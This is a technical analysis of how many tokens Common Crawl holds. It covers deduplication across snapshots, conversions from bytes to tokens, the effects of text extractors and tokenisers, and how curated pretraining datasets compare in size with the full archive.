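*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual training corpus that uses the same deduplication settings as FineWeb, its mainly English predecessor. Each document gets 14 groups of eight hash values, computed from its five-word sequences. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one group. If their similarity is s, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − s^8)^14, which is 77% for s = 0.75 and 5% for s = 0.5.

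*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that 20 trillion tokens remained after deduplicating each snapshot separately. The FineWeb team then tried several ways of removing repetition across all the snapshots:

| Further deduplication across snapshots | Tokens removed | Tokens left (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Keep one document per URL | 71.5% | 5.6 |
| Keep one copy of each line | 77.8% | 4.4 |
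| Keep one copy of each three-line passage, ignoring differences in numbers | 80.9% | 3.7 |
| Keep one copy of each line of ten or more words, then drop documents with fewer than three sentences | 85% | 2.9 |

Keeping one document per URL left 28% of the tokens, close to the 29% of captures that were unique URLs in Nagel's count. The 20 trillion tokens therefore include about three and a half versions of each page on average. Some of those versions have different text, so the 71.5% of tokens removed overstates the repetition due to revisits, but it also excludes copies of the same text at different URLs. The line-based methods have another bias, because they remove menus and stock phrases from otherwise distinct pages.

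None of these methods produced better language models than deduplicating each snapshot separately, so FineWeb left the repetition between snapshots in place. This result concerns training and doesn't measure how much distinct text there is. *FineWeb2* deduplicated each language across snapshots, which generally produced better models, although the benefit varied greatly between languages.

For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) removed exact copies of the extracted text across all 101 snapshots, but used MinHash to remove near-duplicates only within each snapshot. A page whose text changed by one word between two crawls can therefore appear twice in their corpus. Token totals for corpora that keep near-duplicates from different snapshots count much of the same text more than once.

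### The claim that 66% of a snapshot is duplicate content

Kumar, Kakde and colleagues (2024) state in *Krutrim LLM*, a report on training data for Indian languages, that a typical snapshot has about 3 billion pages, of which 2 billion were already in earlier snapshots. They conclude that about 66% of each snapshot is duplicate content, though their abstract gives the figure as 70% of pages.

The premise was about right at the time, since 68% of captures in the May/June 2023 snapshot were of URLs crawled before. But the conclusion does not follow, because a revisited URL may return different content. Any two snapshots share only a few per cent of their digests, so 66% is far too high if "duplicate" means identical bytes.

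It is more plausible for near-identical text. Kumar and colleagues observed that a page's content tends to stay mostly the same when the crawler returns within about a year. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compared two generations of South Slavic web corpora and found that the percentage of shared texts was roughly 1.2 times the percentage of shared URLs, plus 1.3 percentage points. Texts overlapped more than URLs did, presumably because some texts had moved to new addresses or existed at several. At 66% shared URLs, the formula predicts about 82% shared text. But it describes cleaned text from a different crawler, and there is no particular reason to expect the same relationship in Common Crawl.

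The best test is the deduplication by Kumar and colleagues, who processed 93 snapshots in batches covering one to two years, using MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.7. After language identification and basic filtering, their token counts for 11 Indian languages total 175.8 million before deduplication and 90.7 million after it, a reduction of 48%. The reduction was 36% for Hindi, 45% for Bengali and 72% for Tamil. Larger batches would have caught more repetition, so 48% is probably a low estimate for these languages, which make up only a small part of the archive.

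The 66% is therefore a reasonable figure for revisited addresses in 2023, but it does not measure duplicate content. The share of revisited addresses also varies between snapshots, with captures of URLs that were not new making up 47% of the November/December 2020 snapshot and 77% of the June 2026 one.

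## Converting pages and bytes into tokens

Since Common Crawl publishes no token counts, analysts either multiply the number of captures by the average amount of text per page or extract the text and run it through a tokeniser, the program that splits it into tokens. For the October 2026 snapshot, these methods give about 2 to 7 trillion tokens. Most of the spread comes from how much of a page counts as text and how many bytes make up a token.

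### Calculating from averages

The calculation needs three numbers:

tokens = captures × bytes of plain text per page ÷ bytes per token

The inputs below come from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a forecast by the research group Epoch of when language models will have used up the public text that people have written. From Common Crawl's statistics, they estimate that an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, with a 95% interval of 6,100 to 8,200. They put a token at 4 bytes, with an interval of 2 to 5. An average page therefore has 7,000 ÷ 4 = 1,750 tokens. For October 2026:

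- Plain text: 2.16 billion captures × 7,000 bytes ≈ 15.1 terabytes
- Tokens: 15.1 terabytes ÷ 4 bytes ≈ 3.8 trillion

The result could be anywhere from 2.6 trillion to 8.9 trillion if both inputs can vary across their full intervals. Uncertainty in the number of bytes per token accounts for most of that range.

The 7,000-byte figure is also somewhat out of date. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the average page had about 6,100 bytes of text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and was growing by 2 to 4% a year. If that growth continued, the average for 2026 would be 9,100 to 10,000 bytes, and the October snapshot would contain 4.9 to 5.4 trillion tokens.

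The size of the WET files provides a check. Common Crawl gives only their compressed size, 5.85 TiB (6.43 terabytes), so the check requires a compression ratio. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) give figures for calculating one in *CCNet*, which describes Facebook AI's software for turning snapshots into separate text collections for each language. The February 2019 snapshot contained 24 terabytes of plain text, and they regrouped its WET files into 1,600 pieces of 5 gigabytes each, or 8 terabytes in total. They don't say that the 5 gigabytes is a compressed size, but 24 terabytes of text would not otherwise fit, so the ratio is about 3:1.

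- Plain text: 6.43 terabytes × 3 ≈ 19.3 terabytes
- Text per capture: 19.3 terabytes ÷ 2.16 billion ≈ 8,900 bytes
- Tokens: 19.3 terabytes ÷ 4 bytes ≈ 4.8 trillion

This is 28% more than the 3.8 trillion from Epoch's average and close to the figure that allows for growth. The ratio is approximate, and values of 2.5 and 3.5 would give 4.0 and 5.6 trillion. Still, 7,000 bytes is probably too low for a current snapshot if you count all the text in the WET files.

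### Dividing the wrong size by four

A common mistake is to take the uncompressed size in the release announcement, which is mostly HTML code, and divide it by four. The table shows what happens with each of the sizes for October 2026:

| Size | Terabytes | Divided by 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed content | 408.1 | 102 trillion |
| WARC files, compressed | 94.8 | 24 trillion |
| WET files, compressed | 6.4 | 1.6 trillion |
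| WET files, unpacked (estimate) | 19.3 | 4.8 trillion |

Only the last row divides plain text by the size of a token. The first result is 27 times the 3.8 trillion tokens from Epoch's inputs and 21 times the estimate from the WET files. Using the compressed size of the WET files gives a result that is too low by a factor of about three.

Villalobos and colleagues note that whole pages are 10 to 20 times larger than their plain text. The ratio has been rising, from about 15 in October 2021, when the average page was 120 kB and that year's average text was 8,200 bytes, to about 21 in October 2026, when the average page was 189 kB and its text an estimated 8,900 bytes. Dividing a snapshot's uncompressed size by four to estimate its tokens therefore overestimates recent snapshots by more than old ones.

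### Counting tokens directly

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tokenised the text of all 5.1 million Common Crawl WARC files from 2013 to 2022 to prepare a benchmark in which participants compete to select the best training data from a common pool. They extracted the text from the HTML with a program called resiliparse and counted tokens with the tokeniser of GPT-NeoX, an open language model. They left out later snapshots, partly to avoid large amounts of text written by language models.

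The resulting collection, DCLM-Pool, has 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents, an average of 1,200 per document. This is a raw count, since Li and colleagues did not filter or deduplicate the pool.

The number of documents is smaller than the number of captures. Nagel's total of 240 billion captures up to early 2023, less the 8.5 billion in the old ARC files, leaves about 231.5 billion for the same years. DCLM-Pool therefore has a document for 86% of the captures. Most of the others are probably PDFs and other files that are not HTML, which made up about a tenth of the April 2026 snapshot, along with pages that yielded no text. The average per capture is thus lower than the average per document:

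240 trillion tokens ÷ 231.5 billion captures ≈ 1,040 tokens

Epoch's 1,750 tokens per page would have predicted 405 trillion tokens for these snapshots, 69% more than the direct count.

### The choice of text extractor

Much of that gap comes from menus and other text around the main content. Li and colleagues compared resiliparse with the WET files and with trafilatura, another extraction program, on ten WARC files containing about 900,000 pages:

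| Source of the text | Characters per page | Tokens per page | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| WET files | 6,580 | 2,824 | 2.3 |
| resiliparse | 3,227 | 1,329 | 2.4 |
| trafilatura | 2,901 | 1,179 | 2.5 |

The last column is the second column divided by the third. The WET files contain more than twice as many tokens per page as either program's output.

One page in the comparison is a list of American flea markets that *The New York Times* printed in 1990. The WET version has long menus of newspaper sections before and after the list, along with search boxes and subscription links. Resiliparse drops the menus but keeps the date and a notice about the digital archive. Trafilatura keeps little besides the list.

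All three counts are correct. The WET figure is appropriate for counting all the words on a page, but developers of language models usually want a count closer to the other two. With the same filtering, models that Li and colleagues trained on text from resiliparse or trafilatura did better on their benchmark than models trained on WET text. They chose resiliparse because it runs about eight times as fast as trafilatura.

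Epoch's range of 6,100 to 8,200 bytes is close to the size of the WET text, so it probably includes menus too. This explains why the calculation from averages gives more tokens than DCLM-Pool has.

### Languages and tokenisers

A ratio of 4 bytes per token is typical of English prose. Villalobos and colleagues tested three tokenisers on 1,000 pages from RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web text, and found 4.2 to 4.4 characters per token. The unfiltered pages in the table above have only 2.3 to 2.5. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, and tokenisers tend to split text in other languages into shorter pieces. Lists of links, product codes and similar fragments probably lower the average further.

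A character can take up more than one byte. In UTF-8, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two, and a Chinese character usually three. If an average page has 7,000 to 8,200 bytes of WET text and 2,824 tokens, a token is about 2.5 to 2.9 bytes. This is within Epoch's interval of 2 to 5 but well below its central value of 4. The page sizes and token counts come from different samples, so this estimate is rough. At 2.9 bytes per token, the October WET files would contain 6.7 trillion tokens, compared with 4.8 trillion at 4 bytes per token.

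The choice of tokeniser makes little difference to token counts for English. On the RefinedWeb pages, the tokenisers of three older models (BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet) averaged 621, 645 and 653 tokens per page, a spread of 5%. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser has no significant effect on the count, but their figures for modern Chinese poetry show a larger difference, with 2.1 characters per token for GPT-4's tokeniser and 3.22 for that of Cohere's Command R+ model. GPT-4's tokeniser would produce about 50% more tokens from the same poems. Anyone reporting a token count for all languages therefore needs to state which tokeniser they used.

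### A count for one language after deduplication

Wenzek and colleagues counted 532 billion English tokens in the February 2019 snapshot. At 4 bytes per token, the snapshot's 24 terabytes of text would be about 6 trillion tokens, 11 times as many. The figures are compatible because the smaller count excludes other languages and most repeated text.

To find repeated paragraphs, the software converts each one to lower case, replaces digits with zeros, and strips punctuation and accents. It then computes a hash of the result and removes paragraphs whose hashes match. This removes many menus, cookie warnings and contact details as well as copied articles. Wenzek and colleagues reported that repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the snapshot's text.

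Less text remains when the software searches more widely for copies. Comparing paragraphs within only one of the 1,600 pieces left 42% of the characters, and comparing across 100 pieces left 28%. To save memory, Wenzek and colleagues compared paragraphs across 50 pieces at a time, about 3% of the snapshot, so the 532 billion tokens still include some repetition.

If English text shrank by the same 70%, the snapshot had about 1.8 trillion English tokens before this step (532 billion ÷ 0.3). Afterwards, the 706 million English documents averaged about 750 tokens each. Russian had the next most tokens, with 101 billion, followed by Chinese with 92 billion. Each language has its own tokeniser, so these counts aren't strictly comparable with one another or with DCLM-Pool's.

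### How Epoch reached 130 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens, with an interval of 100 to 260 trillion. This looks too low given their statement that Common Crawl has over 250 billion pages, which would come to about 440 trillion tokens at 1,750 tokens per page.

They do not set out the calculation, but an appendix mentions that Common Crawl has 75 billion unique URLs. That number reproduces both the estimate and, nearly, its interval:

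- At 4 bytes per token: 75 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 131 trillion
- At 5 bytes per token: 75 billion × 7,000 ÷ 5 = 105 trillion
- At 2 bytes per token: 75 billion × 7,000 ÷ 2 ≈ 263 trillion

The estimate of 130 trillion tokens therefore almost certainly covers one version of each URL, not every capture. It also fits Nagel's count of 70 billion unique URLs in early 2023. DCLM-Pool is larger, at 240 trillion tokens, because it includes repeat captures, even though its text extraction is stricter.

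The paper's 250 billion is also easy to misread because it is the central estimate for the number of pages in Google's index. Villalobos and colleagues use that number and Common Crawl's average page to estimate that the whole indexed web, not Common Crawl alone, contains 510 trillion tokens of text.

### The whole archive

The same averages can be applied to the 339 billion captures that the archive held in September 2026:

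| Basis | Tokens per capture | October 2026 snapshot (trillions) | Whole archive (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Pool tokens ÷ captures | 1,040 | 2.2 | 350 |
| DCLM-Pool tokens ÷ documents | 1,200 | 2.6 | 410 |
| Epoch's inputs | 1,750 | 3.8 | 590 |
| WET text (2.12 times the first row) | 2,200 | 4.8 | 750 |

The factor of 2.12 is the ratio of WET tokens to resiliparse tokens in the sample of ten WARC files (2,824 ÷ 1,329).

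The better of the two DCLM-Pool estimates for text without most of the menus is 350 trillion tokens. The other, based on 1,200 tokens per capture, is correct only if every PDF and empty page yielded a document. The 350 trillion may be a little low, because over a quarter of the captures date from 2023 or later and pages have probably become longer. The estimate for all the text on the pages is 590 to 750 trillion tokens, or more if a token averages fewer than 4 bytes.

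If the 339 billion includes robots.txt files after all, these estimates are less than 2% too high, a much smaller error than the choice of extractor can cause.

All of these totals include repeat visits to the same URL. Counting each of the archive's roughly 100 billion different URLs only once would give 120 trillion tokens at 1,200 per page, or 175 trillion at 1,750. The higher figure is the current equivalent of Epoch's 130 trillion. The 120 and 175 trillion totals still include identical or nearly identical text at different URLs.

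### What curated datasets keep

Datasets for training language models contain only a small part of this text:

- DCLM-Baseline, which Li and colleagues selected from DCLM-Pool, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.
- Nemotron-CC, an English dataset from NVIDIA, has 6.3 trillion tokens. Language models generated 1.9 trillion of them, which leaves 4.4 trillion from the original pages.
- RedPajama-V2 has 30 trillion tokens, according to Li and colleagues.
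- Atlantic-CC, which Liang (2026), in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, released in December, has 17.1 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues expected that developers could use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models noticeably worse. For 130 trillion tokens, that would be 13 to 52 trillion, and the sizes of RedPajama-V2 and Atlantic-CC both fall within that range.

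The size of a curated dataset is a poor guide to the size of its source. Liang gave a language model the raw HTML of web pages and a description of useful training text, and had it convert each page into text or discard it. From the same pool of pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Running a large model on every page would be too expensive, so Liang trained three much smaller models to imitate its decisions and used them to build Atlantic-CC.

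By these ratios, Nemotron-CC's method keeps about ten times as much text as DCLM's from the same pages, but the published Nemotron-CC dataset is less than twice the size of DCLM-Baseline. The two datasets were presumably built from different snapshots and deduplicated to different degrees.

Adding datasets together doesn't give the size of the archive either. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection of 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens in total. Some of that material comes from sources other than Common Crawl, and deduplication across the datasets removed 2.13 trillion tokens, or 8%. The total also omits most of the archive's text, because the makers of the individual datasets had already discarded it.
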